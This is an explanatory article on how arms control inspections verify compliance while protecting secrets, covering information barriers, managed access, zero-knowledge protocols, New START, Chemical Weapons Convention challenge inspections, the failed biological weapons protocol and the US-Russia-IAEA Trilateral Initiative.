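# Information barriers, managed access and zero-knowledge protocols in arms control inspections

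## The problem of proving compliance without revealing secrets

Information barriers, managed access and zero-knowledge protocols are methods of checking a claim about a weapon or a site while the owner keeps the details secret. They matter most in arms control, where states agree to limit or destroy weapons and then want evidence that the other side is doing so. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) describes the purpose of this kind of verification as letting the parties to an agreement determine whether the behaviour they observe fits the restrictions they accepted. The host is the state or firm that owns the site or object being inspected, and the inspector is the party, from another state or an international body, that checks the host's claim.

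The evidence that would prove compliance is often secret. *The role of non-nuclear weapons states in a disarmament regime* (Heireng and Enger, 2010) describes the limits on an inspector from a state without nuclear weapons who comes to watch a nuclear-armed state dismantle a warhead. The inspector can expect no physical access to the warhead, no technical drawings, no exact weights, heavily censored paperwork, and no figure for the amount or isotopic make-up of the uranium or plutonium inside. (Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in atomic weight, and weapons need particular ones.) The inspector sees only a closed container and has to rely on the host's account of what it holds. At a chemical plant, the inspector has to be satisfied that no weapons are made there, while the firm wants to keep outsiders from learning how it makes its other products.

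A radiation reading of the container good enough to convince the inspector would also reveal much of the weapon's design. Each isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and the casing and explosives around the nuclear material absorb some of them, so anyone with the complete spectrum could estimate the material's composition, shape and weight.

In 1967 the US government tested how limits on access affect inspectors' accuracy. In an exercise called Field Test 34, it showed inspection teams 72 weapon shapes, 40 real and 32 fake, and gave the teams different levels of access. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review of British research on the subject, reports that teams with the least access judged fewer than half of the items correctly, and teams with the most access about 80 per cent. Calling every item genuine would have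 scored 56 per cent. The final report on the exercise concluded that high certainty requires a high level of access, which conflicts with the protection of classified information, and that the parties would have to compromise. British officials later set their own programme the harder target of high confidence with no release of sensitive information. They thought verification technology had improved since 1967, and they started from zero release partly to find out where the sensitive points lay.

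### Three kinds of secret

Hosts have different reasons for secrecy, and the reasons leave different amounts of room for a bargain.

National security is the most familiar reason for secrecy. A state hides where its warheads are, how many it has and how they work because an enemy could use the knowledge. Heireng and Enger add that governments guard nuclear weapons more closely than most other military assets because they regard them as a last resort that has to survive until the very end of a war. These secrets belong to the host, which can choose to give some up. Heireng and Enger suggest that it may be time to reconsider some of them, since experts in many states without nuclear weapons now know a great deal from the civilian nuclear industry.

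A host may not be free to share design information even if it wants to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Article I forbids them to assist, encourage or induce any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids the other members to receive, make or acquire them. Anderson and colleagues explain that these articles are commonly read as forbidding anyone to pass on design information revealed during an inspection. The United Kingdom and some other states read them more strictly, and hold that the inspection must not reveal such information even to the inspector. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British officials were also concerned about terrorists, and wanted procedures that would disclose nothing to any individual, regardless of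 nationality or credentials. They considered giving a few "privileged inspectors" access to the secrets but decided against it.

Heireng and Enger regard non-proliferation, as the treaty defines it, as non-negotiable. The British position was slightly more flexible: officials could in principle recommend to ministers that information be released if adequate verification proved impossible otherwise. Inspections between two nuclear-weapon states raise fewer proliferation concerns because each already knows how to build the weapon, but most of their national-security concerns remain.

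Inspections of civilian industry can expose commercial secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows such inspections, and its access rules let a host shield what has no bearing on the treaty. The Convention bans chemical weapons for its members but leaves them free to share the chemistry for peaceful purposes, so the host does not need to hide the composition of a nerve agent. A chemical firm wants to protect its recipes, process conditions and customer list, and it can often conceal these while still showing inspectors what they came to see. The owner of a warhead cannot do this, because the inspector needs evidence about the secret itself.

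### Why earlier treaties counted missiles

American and Soviet negotiators avoided most of this problem by limiting things that inspectors and satellites could count. A warhead ready for long-range use needs something to carry it, and missile silos, submarines and bombers are large and distinctive. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) gives this as the reason verification could work without anyone examining a warhead. The strategic arms agreements of the 1970s relied only on satellites and other intelligence. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START) let inspectors onto the bases. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), the parties credited every missile of a given type with the same number of warheads, and inspectors only confirmed that a missile carried no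 more than that. This inflated the totals. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010), the last START data exchange, in July 2009, showed the United States with more than 5,900 deployed warheads when the Pentagon put the number below 2,200.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, brought inspectors closer to the warheads themselves. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, and it allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere. The host could cover the cones as long as the inspectors could still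 count them.

Inspectors did not have to establish that a cone held a genuine warhead, because under a ceiling on deployed warheads a host has no motive to present a fake that would only use up its own allowance. The cheating that mattered was declaring a warhead as something else, and inspectors had neutron detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear. In dismantlement, by contrast, a host that wants to keep its warheads gains by handing over a convincing fake, so the inspector needs evidence about the inside of the object.

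Counting missiles also cannot account for warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement, or for many short-range weapons. Glaser and colleagues expected that verifying limits on these would require fundamentally new methods. The gap matters more as arsenals shrink. Jerome Wiesner, later science adviser to President Kennedy, argued in 1961 that each hidden weapon counts for more as the total approaches zero, so verification must become stricter. In their 2010 history *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo accept this logic but observe that practice has not followed it. START had elaborate inspection rules, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 had none, and New START brought strict ones back.

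### New START after its expiry

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had extended it once, for five years, in 2021, and Russia suspended it in February 2023, according to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026). Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that the two largest nuclear powers now have no legally binding limits on their deployed strategic weapons. In September 2025, President Putin had proposed that both sides informally keep to the central limits for another year, but the US government had not formally answered when the treaty expired. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did.

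On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen, China, and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps toward limits on arsenals, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it gave no timetable. Daryl Kimball wrote in Arms Control Today's December editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China in any format.

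If talks do begin, they will probably raise the warhead problem. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in February that an agreement should take account of all Russian nuclear weapons, and he criticised New START for leaving out the short-range ones, of which Russia has more. Inspectors could not verify a limit on those weapons by counting silos.

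### Three families of method

Managed access lets inspectors enter a site under the host's control, on terms the two sides have negotiated. The host may shield unrelated secrets but must still address the inspectors' concern. Similarly, a tenant may clear the desk and lock a cupboard when a gas engineer comes to trace a leak in a flat. If the engineer suspects the cupboard, the tenant has to open it a little or let the engineer hold a gas detector to the door.

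An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that processes a secret measurement out of sight and shows the inspector only an agreed result, typically a green or red light. A shop could check customers' ages this way, with a machine that reads the date of birth from an identity card and lights a green lamp for anyone over 18, without showing the shopkeeper the date. The customer has to trust that the machine keeps no copy of the date, and the shopkeeper has to trust that the lamp is correct.

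A zero-knowledge protocol convinces the inspector that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers devised such protocols for mathematical statements, and Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice wants to convince Bob that her two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. If the buckets match in all nine pairs, he has good reason to think that they match in the tenth too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts both. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob cannot work out that number because he does not know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

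If the bags hold different numbers of marbles, Alice can hide this only by rigging one pair of buckets so that the difference cancels out. She succeeds only if Bob leaves that pair until last, a chance of one in ten. If they repeat the procedure with fresh buckets, her chance falls to one in a hundred after two rounds and one in a thousand after three. No one ever counts the marbles in a bag, so there is no record of the number that could leak.

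### How the two sides come to trust a test

Before a host agrees to an instrument, it wants assurance that the instrument will not leak the host's secrets. Arms controllers call this certification. What they call authentication is the inspector's assurance that the instrument works as agreed and reports real measurements. The inspector needs this because the equipment will most likely stay with the host before use, and the host could tamper with it.

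Making a device easier to certify can make it harder to authenticate, and vice versa. The obvious way for inspectors to authenticate a device is to open it, test it on their own objects and take it home for closer examination, preferably after it has measured a warhead. But the host will not let a device leave after such a measurement, because it may still hold the data. A sealed box with a single lamp is easier to certify, but an inspector cannot easily distinguish it from one whose lamp is always green. Changing the supplier only changes which side has reason to be suspicious. Anderson and colleagues report that the British programme assumed the host would supply the equipment, if only because anything used near explosives and nuclear material has to meet the host's safety standards. Glaser and colleagues argue that information barriers make certification and authentication harder still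 by adding complexity, and this is their main reason for trying a zero-knowledge protocol.

An instrument that both sides trust can still be a poor test. A good test needs completeness, meaning that genuine items pass, and soundness, meaning that false items fail, even when the host deliberately presents one as genuine (a hoax). In the marble game, an honest Alice always passes, and Bob can make the test as sound as he likes by asking for more rounds. Physical measurements are less exact, because warheads of one type differ slightly in manufacture and every particle count contains some statistical noise. The parties therefore have to settle on a tolerance, which will fail genuine warheads if it is too tight and may let a hoax pass if it is too loose.

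The parties also have to agree on what the instrument should look for. An attribute test checks whether the object has agreed properties, such as more than a set mass of plutonium. With this test, the parties can avoid having classified items present before or during the inspection, and it was still the preferred approach in 2012. However, Glaser and colleagues point out that a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly which diversions of material the test will miss. A template test checks whether the object matches a reference item that both sides already accept as genuine. It can tell one type of warhead from another and show that no nuclear material is missing, but it is hard to find a reference item that the inspector can trust.

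Either test gives the inspector information about the object only at the moment of measurement. At other times, seals, tags and surveillance provide a chain of custody, showing that nobody has swapped or altered the item. Inspectors cannot watch it throughout, because dismantling a warhead can take months and the nuclear material may then be stored for years. Under the British scheme that Anderson and colleagues reviewed, inspectors may not be in the room while technicians dismantle the warhead. They examine the room before and after, and rely on the tags and seals of the containers that go in and come out.

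## Chemical Weapons Convention challenge inspections

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another member of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection, an international inspection of any site on the other's territory. The suspected state has no right to refuse. The inspectors belong to the Technical Secretariat, the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. The Secretariat also makes routine inspections of sites that governments have declared. It made about 6,600 of these inspections between April 1997 and October 2017, according to Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. A government making chemical weapons in secret would be unlikely to declare the plant, but a challenge inspection can reach an undeclared site, including a military base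 or a private firm with its own secrets.

### From "anywhere, anytime" to managed access

In April 1984 the US vice-president, George H. W. Bush, presented a draft treaty in Geneva that provided for very intrusive inspections on demand. The American slogan was "anywhere, anytime". Few people expected the Soviet Union to agree, but in August 1987 it accepted mandatory challenge inspections. Western governments then had to think harder about what foreign inspectors might see at their own bases, laboratories and factories.

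In the late 1980s Britain ran a series of practice inspections at its own military sites, some of them highly sensitive. Officials concluded that a host could usually answer the inspectors' concern without exposing unrelated secrets, provided it could negotiate what they saw and how. Britain became a leading advocate of this approach, called managed access, and later tested it with Norway for verifying warhead dismantlement. In 1991 the United States gave up its proposal for "anywhere, anytime" inspections and, with Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed rules that gave the host more time and control.

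Britain had also foreseen that states might hesitate to make an accusation. In 1989 it proposed letting any state request an "ad hoc inspection" of another's facilities without alleging a breach, as Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, describes in his chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). Developing countries thought this too similar to a challenge inspection and did not want more inspectors at their industrial sites, so the proposal failed.

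### An inspection by the clock

Article IX of the Convention establishes the right to a challenge inspection. Part X of the Verification Annex sets out the timetable, and its text is on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site under *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

The state that wants the inspection writes to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. It names the suspected state, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the observer it will send with the team. It also has to explain its concern, name the treaty provisions at stake and supply "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The director-general acknowledges the request within an hour and chooses the inspectors, none of whom may come from either state.

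The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty, and only by a three-quarters majority of all its members. That means 31 votes, so 11 states can prevent the Council from stopping the inspection by withholding theirs. Asada points out that absent members and abstainers in effect help the requesting state. He concludes that an inspection would go ahead almost automatically once a state requested it.

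The requesting state can withhold the exact location at first, but the host must have it at least 12 hours before the team lands. Later deadlines run from the team's arrival at the point of entry. For a site the host has not already declared, they are as follows.

| Hours after arrival | What has to happen by then |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The host receives the request and the location of the site |
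| 12 | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | The host brings the team to the perimeter |
| 108 | The host gives the team access inside the requested perimeter |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The last line assumes that the host uses all the time available before granting access, since the inspection itself may take up to 84 hours. Access to declared sites is faster. The team must reach them within 24 hours of landing, and for most of these sites the briefing before access may take no more than three hours.

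Much of the delay at other sites comes from the perimeter, the line around the area to be inspected. The requesting state draws it at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the host objects, it proposes an alternative. Under paragraph 17 of Part X, the alternative must contain the whole of the requested area, so a host can only make the perimeter larger. Greengarden supposes that Syria would have answered such a request with a much narrower perimeter, which this rule forbids. Drawing on the work of the chemical weapons expert Jonathan Tucker, Greengarden explains that a host might want a larger perimeter because a distant line keeps inspectors away from sensitive buildings while they wait, and a larger area gives them more places to search.

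If the two sides still disagree, the host takes the team to the host's alternative perimeter, where negotiations continue. If they have not agreed after 72 hours, that perimeter becomes final. The host can therefore get the perimeter it wants by prolonging the negotiations, but the inspectors keep their right to enter the area originally requested by hour 108, so they lose only up to three days.

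During those days both sides monitor the exits. The host must begin by hour 12, using traffic logs, photographs or video. Asada remarks that the host's monitoring would be meaningless if it intended to hide evidence. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they do the recording themselves. They may check departing vehicles under managed access, but may not search people or private passenger cars. They may also take air, soil, wipe and effluent samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

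A host could have about 120 hours to prepare, counting the 12 hours' notice. Whether that is too long depends on what the host has to hide. Asada cites arms control experts who thought that traces would survive in reaction vessels even after extensive cleaning, and Greengarden describes a forensic team that found sarin and mustard gas residues in a Kurdish village more than four years after Iraqi aircraft had bombed it. A nerve-agent factory would be hard to clean up in five days, but a store of filled shells or chlorine cylinders would be easier to move, and chlorine disperses quickly.

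Whether an inspection is good enough depends on its purpose. Verification experts often ask whether a system can detect a militarily significant violation in time for other states to respond. Asada reports that one ton of chemical was once suggested in the US Senate as the threshold, and that negotiators in Geneva had a similar figure in mind. Production on that scale is difficult to hide. But the treaty prohibits much smaller quantities if they are for weapons, and a terrorist attack would need far less than a ton, so an inspection that meets the military standard could still miss a breach.

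### What the host may hide, and what it still owes

Paragraph 38 obliges the host to provide access inside the perimeter, but the host and the inspectors negotiate the extent of access to any particular place. The host must allow the greatest degree of access it can, taking into account its constitutional duties on property and searches. It may also protect national security, but it may not use either ground to conceal a breach.

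Paragraph 48 lists measures that the host may take to protect matters unrelated to chemical weapons:

- removing sensitive papers from offices
- putting covers, or shrouds, over displays, stores and equipment
- logging off computers and turning off data displays
- restricting sample analysis to the presence or absence of chemicals on the treaty's lists, or of their breakdown products
- asking inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of buildings, a technique called random selective access
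- in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site

Under paragraph 42, a host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to clarify the concern by other means. Paragraph 49 applies the same standard to every building, container, vehicle or object that the host has shielded. Paragraph 50 suggests methods such as lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look into a closed room from the doorway.

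Suppose inspectors suspect that a hangar at an air base houses a chemical reactor. The host has a secret radar in the hangar and covers it before they arrive. The inspectors can see that something large is under the sheet, so the host has to show that it is not a reactor. It could uncover one end, or let the inspectors take wipe samples from the floor around it. When the secret is unrelated to the inspectors' question, as it is here, the host can usually provide evidence that answers the question without revealing the secret.

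The inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods they think acceptable, collect only facts relevant to the concern, and discard material that turns out to be irrelevant. But they do not have to accept the host's account of what is reasonable. In their report, they assess how much access and cooperation they received and how far it allowed them to do their job, so a host that refuses access can expect the report to mention it.

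Protecting confidential information during sampling also limits what inspectors can detect. In another chapter of Thakur and Haru, Robert Mathews, a defence scientist who helped draft the Convention, describes "blinded" analytical equipment. Its software compares a sample with a restricted database and reports only whether a relevant chemical is present. This simple information barrier keeps a firm's other products out of the results, but it can find only what is in the database. The OPCW's scientific advisers recommended adding some chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists, which would help inspectors detect new agents. Chlorine is not listed because industry uses it so widely. Finding it at a factory would prove little by itself, since it is a chemical weapon only when someone intends to use it as one.

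Constitutional law can also limit inspectors' access. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from unreasonable searches, and inspectors may arrive before officials have obtained a warrant. Under paragraph 41, a host that cannot give full access for that reason is not in breach. Asada considers this a weakness because a state could cite its constitution to keep inspectors out, and he thinks it is uncertain how well the ban on concealment would work in practice.

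The right to inspect "anywhere" also has a geographical limit. A member must try to secure access to its bases in a country outside the treaty, but it complies if it can show that it took all the necessary steps and failed. If both countries are members, it must accept the inspection even if they are enemies. Asada gives the example of the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, where Cuba could request an inspection and the United States would have to accept it.

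### The Confidentiality Annex

Shrouds and negotiated access limit what inspectors see, and the Convention's Confidentiality Annex protects the information they still learn. It requires the OPCW to demand no more information than it needs, classify that information by sensitivity and restrict who can read it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave. The director-general must investigate suspected leaks and can waive the immunity of a staff member responsible for a serious one, though the OPCW itself is not liable.

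The detailed evidence from a challenge inspection goes into an appendix that stays inside the Secretariat. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can point out confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons. The Secretariat adopts the host's proposed changes where possible, but it makes the final decision, so a host cannot delete an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret.

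There is a little evidence on how the system works in ordinary inspections. Mathews reports that the OPCW's confidentiality office received three reports of minor procedural breaches in 2002, none of which led to a disclosure. The record covers only one year and the OPCW compiled it itself, but it involves firms with real secrets and provides more experience than exists for most other methods in this field.

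### The arithmetic of random selective access

Random selective access lets a host with many sensitive buildings keep most of them closed. For example, if illegal work is going on in one of 50 similar buildings, and the inspectors may choose 10 but have no idea which one to look for, they have a 20 per cent chance of choosing it.

If five of the 50 buildings contain evidence of a violation, the chance that inspectors who enter 10 at random miss all five is 45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41, or about 0.31. They therefore reach at least one of the five about 69 per cent of the time. To raise that to 90 per cent, they would need to enter 18 buildings, or 45 if only one building contained evidence.

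As in the marble game, the host has to prepare everything before it knows what the inspector will choose. Bob could check nearly all the buckets because they contained nothing secret, but each building an inspector enters may expose something the host wants to keep secret. Inspectors should announce their choice late and enter quickly, so that the host can't move things after learning it.

Inspectors who reach a guilty building may still find nothing in it. Paragraph 48 allows the same kind of selection inside a building, so if the inspectors may open only half of the rooms, their 20 per cent chance of finding a single guilty room falls to 10 per cent. This calculation assumes that the inspectors have no information about the site, but they choose the buildings themselves, and a team with good intelligence would go straight to the right one. The technique works best for an innocent host and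 for a requesting state that knows where to look.

### What mock inspections taught

No real challenge inspection has taken place, so what is known about how one would work comes from exercises. Mathews describes one that simulated the whole process, from the request through a special session of the Executive Council to the final report. He thought such exercises gave useful experience to the Council and the member states as well as the inspectors.

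Agreeing on the perimeter has been a recurrent difficulty. Greengarden, drawing on a 2011 OPCW exercise, reports that trainers considered an uncooperative host the most likely scenario. An innocent state may be uncooperative because the accusation offends it, and a guilty one has reasons to delay, so a team might find it hard to tell them apart in the first few days. Greengarden suggests that teams arrive with several perimeters already drawn, to shorten the bargaining.

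Challenge inspections have a 12-hour deadline, so they also depend on routine arrangements. The treaty requires states to arrange visas, points of entry and radio frequencies in advance. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that, at the end of May 2025, 144 member states had issued or promised inspectors two-year visas, or did not require visas. Another 29 gave visas for a year or less, and 20 had not supplied usable information. Fifty-one states had not designated a point of entry, and 107 had given no details of the radio frequencies that inspectors could use.

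The OPCW also has to keep its inspectors trained for challenge inspections, though none has ever taken place. In May 2025, thirteen inspectors trained with live chemical agents in Slovakia, rehearsing complicated scenarios that included sampling and chain of custody. But most inspectors may serve for no more than seven years, and the OPCW loses their experience when they leave. In November 2024 the member states allowed the director-general to rehire former inspectors, and the OPCW reports that this has helped.

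Challenge inspection exercises can show whether a team could do its job at a sensitive site with a difficult but law-abiding host. They provide much less evidence about a host that is prepared to break the rules, because the hosts in exercises are volunteers with little at stake politically if the inspectors find something.

### Why no state has asked for one

Mathews recalls that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year in the treaty's early life. In July 2025 the OPCW reported that no state had made one since the Convention entered into force in 1997, and no request had become public by the end of November 2026. This record matters for proposals that borrow the mechanism, including some draft AI treaties.

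States have suspected violations without requesting challenge inspections. At the treaty's first review conference, in 2003, the United States accused Iran of stockpiling blister, blood and choking agents and raised concerns about Sudan, but it did not request an inspection of either country. Stricker (2026), in *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program*, writes that the United States, Israel and several of their allies assess that Iran has long had an illicit programme.

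Asada offers several explanations, and the most interesting is that an inspection that finds no evidence could be worse than no inspection at all. The public may wrongly take the lack of evidence as proof of innocence, which would make it harder for a state that believes another is cheating to justify sanctions or military action. Asada sees the same worry in the American position during the negotiations, when the United States strongly opposed letting the OPCW's political bodies determine whether a violation had occurred. After reading the inspection report, the Council may only "address" concerns.

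The requesting state also has to hand over information about its suspicion, which may expose its intelligence sources, and it risks a retaliatory request against its own sites. A retaliatory request would be awkward for the United States, because a 1998 law allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Convention allows no such refusal. Requesting an inspection also damages relations between the two countries. The requesting state bears all these burdens, while the whole membership shares any benefit.

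Fear of abuse has pushed in the same direction. India compared a challenge inspection to entering another person's house and argued that such inspections should never become routine. Many developing countries see them as a last resort after consultations. European governments reply that the treaty only encourages consultation, and Asada thinks the law supports them, since Article IX protects the right to request an inspection before it mentions talks. But even if the text allows a request without prior talks, making one becomes an extreme step if many members regard it that way.

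States have also had easier options than a challenge inspection. Some have cleared up their concerns in bilateral talks. The OPCW lists special missions in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and Syria, which it mounted case by case after the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. Several of these hosts wanted help, as Britain did when it called in the OPCW after the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury. Such a mission can identify a chemical at the scene, but it does not give inspectors access to a suspected factory in another country.

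#### Syria and Sudan

Syria is the hardest case for the view that the easier alternatives to a challenge inspection are enough. It joined the Convention in 2013, and investigators later attributed chemical attacks to its government. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission from 2014, and in November 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections twice a year at the Barzah research centre near Damascus, with unfettered access to all its buildings. The order promised more access than managed access would, but after the Secretariat gave notice on 19 January 2017, Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds. The inspectors arrived on 25 February and did not inspect every area. A second inspection in November 2017 found no listed chemicals. In April 2018, after an attack on the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites, firing 76 missiles at Barzah.

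Greengarden argues that the states that struck Syria should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Syria would have had days to prepare, rather than the more than five weeks it had previously. At least 12 members of the Executive Council had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes, enough to prevent the Council from blocking a request. Several states could have made the request together to spread the risk of retaliation, and they could have used videos of the attacks as evidence without revealing intelligence.

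These are good answers to the political objections, but Greengarden concedes that Syria might have kept the inspectors out, or that they might have found nothing and handed the government a propaganda victory. Later events suggest that there was something to find, though not necessarily at Barzah. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that in May 2026, with the support of the new Syrian authorities, an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared munitions at sites in the north and centre of Syria. Inspectors on a challenge inspection would have needed to know where to go, and would have faced a government determined to stop them.

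Sudan is the current test of the convention's procedures for suspected violations. At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026, its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said that some members had asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX, a milder step than requesting a challenge inspection. She also offered technical help in looking into the reports, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道*, 2026). The Washington Post had reported on a secret stock of chlorine weapons. The OPCW cannot take the matter further by itself because its Secretariat has no power to start an investigation, as it had told the Council a year earlier (OPCW, 2025). Sudan has a seat on the Council, which is examining the allegations, but Matiashe (2026) reports in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan* that other African states will fill the region's seats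 from May 2027.

#### Whether the right deters anyway

Defenders of challenge inspections can argue that they deter violations even if no one requests one. A government considering a secret plant may decide against it because inspectors could arrive within days. Asada considers deterrence central to the system's value. The fact that challenge inspections have not been used does not disprove this, because nobody can count the plants that governments chose not to build.

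The 29 years without a request do weaken the deterrence argument, though. A threat deters only if the violator thinks that someone will carry it out, and a government could now reasonably expect that nobody will. The British government called for challenge inspections to take place reasonably often so that they would become less dramatic. Tucker warned that the longer the mechanism went unused, the heavier the burden of proof would be on the state that eventually used it. Syria used chemical weapons as a member of the convention despite the risk of a challenge inspection, but that risk may still deter more cautious governments.

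One remedy is to separate the inspection from the accusation. In 2000 South Africa proposed a purely technical inspection, halfway between a routine and a challenge inspection. Asada suggests that a state might overcome the initial reluctance by requesting a challenge inspection of a friendly country. He also points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors found in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme beside facilities they had been inspecting. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that lets its own staff visit additional places to resolve an inconsistency, without alleging a breach or needing one government to accuse another.

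### The biological weapons protocol

Negotiators tried to build a similar middle step into a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system. Talks on adding one began in 1995, and in spring 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text. Asada describes three levels of inspection in it: "transparency visits" to declared sites, "clarification visits" to settle questions, and investigations of suspected breaches. Hosts could manage access to protect their secrets.

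The American pharmaceutical industry was not satisfied with that protection and objected particularly to visits that required no evidence of wrongdoing. A chemical firm can conceal its recipe while an inspector tests for sarin, but a biotechnology firm's valuable secret may be a microbe, and even a tiny sample contains its whole genome and can be grown into more. Companies also worried that a visit would make customers and investors suspicious.

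On 25 July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government could not accept the draft protocol and that redrafting could not fix it. He said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk while doing little to catch cheats. Supporters found it hard to accept both objections together, because strengthening the protocol would require giving inspectors more access. They also pointed to trial visits in several countries that had protected the hosts' secrets, and to the chemical inspectors who were already entering private firms under comparable rules.

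Both American complaints could be true at once, however, because biology offers less evidence than chemistry that is both useful to inspectors and harmless to the host. Vaccine makers and defence laboratories have legitimate reasons to keep dangerous microbes, and they grow them in the same kind of equipment as a weapons maker would. A test that showed only whether anthrax was present would therefore be much less conclusive than the same test for sarin. Plants also routinely sterilise their equipment, which removes the kind of traces that a chemical inspector could hope to find. To judge what a laboratory was for, inspectors would need to look at its strains, records and research plans, which are what companies and biodefence programmes most want to protect.

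The other governments did not go ahead without the United States. In December 2001, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year without agreement.

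## The Trilateral Initiative and the first information barriers, 1996–2002

A plutonium weapon component is itself the secret, like a biotechnology firm's microbe. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on an information barrier for inspecting such components. Two earlier experiments had tested what inspectors gain from close access to a warhead and what secrets the host gives up.

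In Field Test 34, an American exercise of 1967, teams had to tell real weapons from fakes, and the organisers counted the classified details exposed at each level of access. According to Cliff and colleagues, the teams' accuracy rose from 48 to 68 per cent when they could look through open access doors and use Geiger counters, and to 75 per cent with cameras and better radiation instruments. Up to that point, examining the weapons had exposed only six classified details. X-ray images raised accuracy by only five more percentage points but increased the number of exposed details to 58. Staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1967), whose plants hosted the exercise, found that inspectors had also learned design information from tools, fixtures and shipping containers, and thought that a single purpose-built facility could prevent this.

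On 5 July 1989, five American scientists measured the warhead of a cruise missile aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava, off Yalta in the Black Sea. No foreign scientists had taken radiation readings on an operational warhead before. The Soviet Union wanted to limit such missiles, and the US government, which had more of them, argued that nobody could verify a limit. The scientists went with a private group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, although their government discouraged them. Their detector ran for about 20 minutes, some 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead, and they kept the complete gamma-ray spectrum. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reported uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and concluded that such an inspection does not reveal detailed design information. Cochran, who led the team, believed that the hosts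 allowed only one reading because a series at different distances could have revealed more. Even the complete spectrum did not remove all doubt, since Anderson and colleagues mention suggestions that the object was not a warhead.

### Plutonium that the owners no longer needed

By the mid-1990s the United States and Russia both had more plutonium than their armed forces required. In September 1996 they and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative to find a way of placing the excess under permanent IAEA monitoring, so that neither country could put it back into weapons. According to *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) by Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, each state would choose which material to submit but could not reverse that choice, and inspections would be compulsory.

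The IAEA already inspected civilian nuclear material under a system called safeguards, but that system did not suit weapon material. The United States had placed ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under voluntary safeguards in 1993, but could withdraw them at will. Normal safeguards also require a state to declare the properties of its material and let inspectors measure it without restriction and take samples. Neither the United States nor Russia could allow this for weapon components without breaking its own secrecy laws and Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

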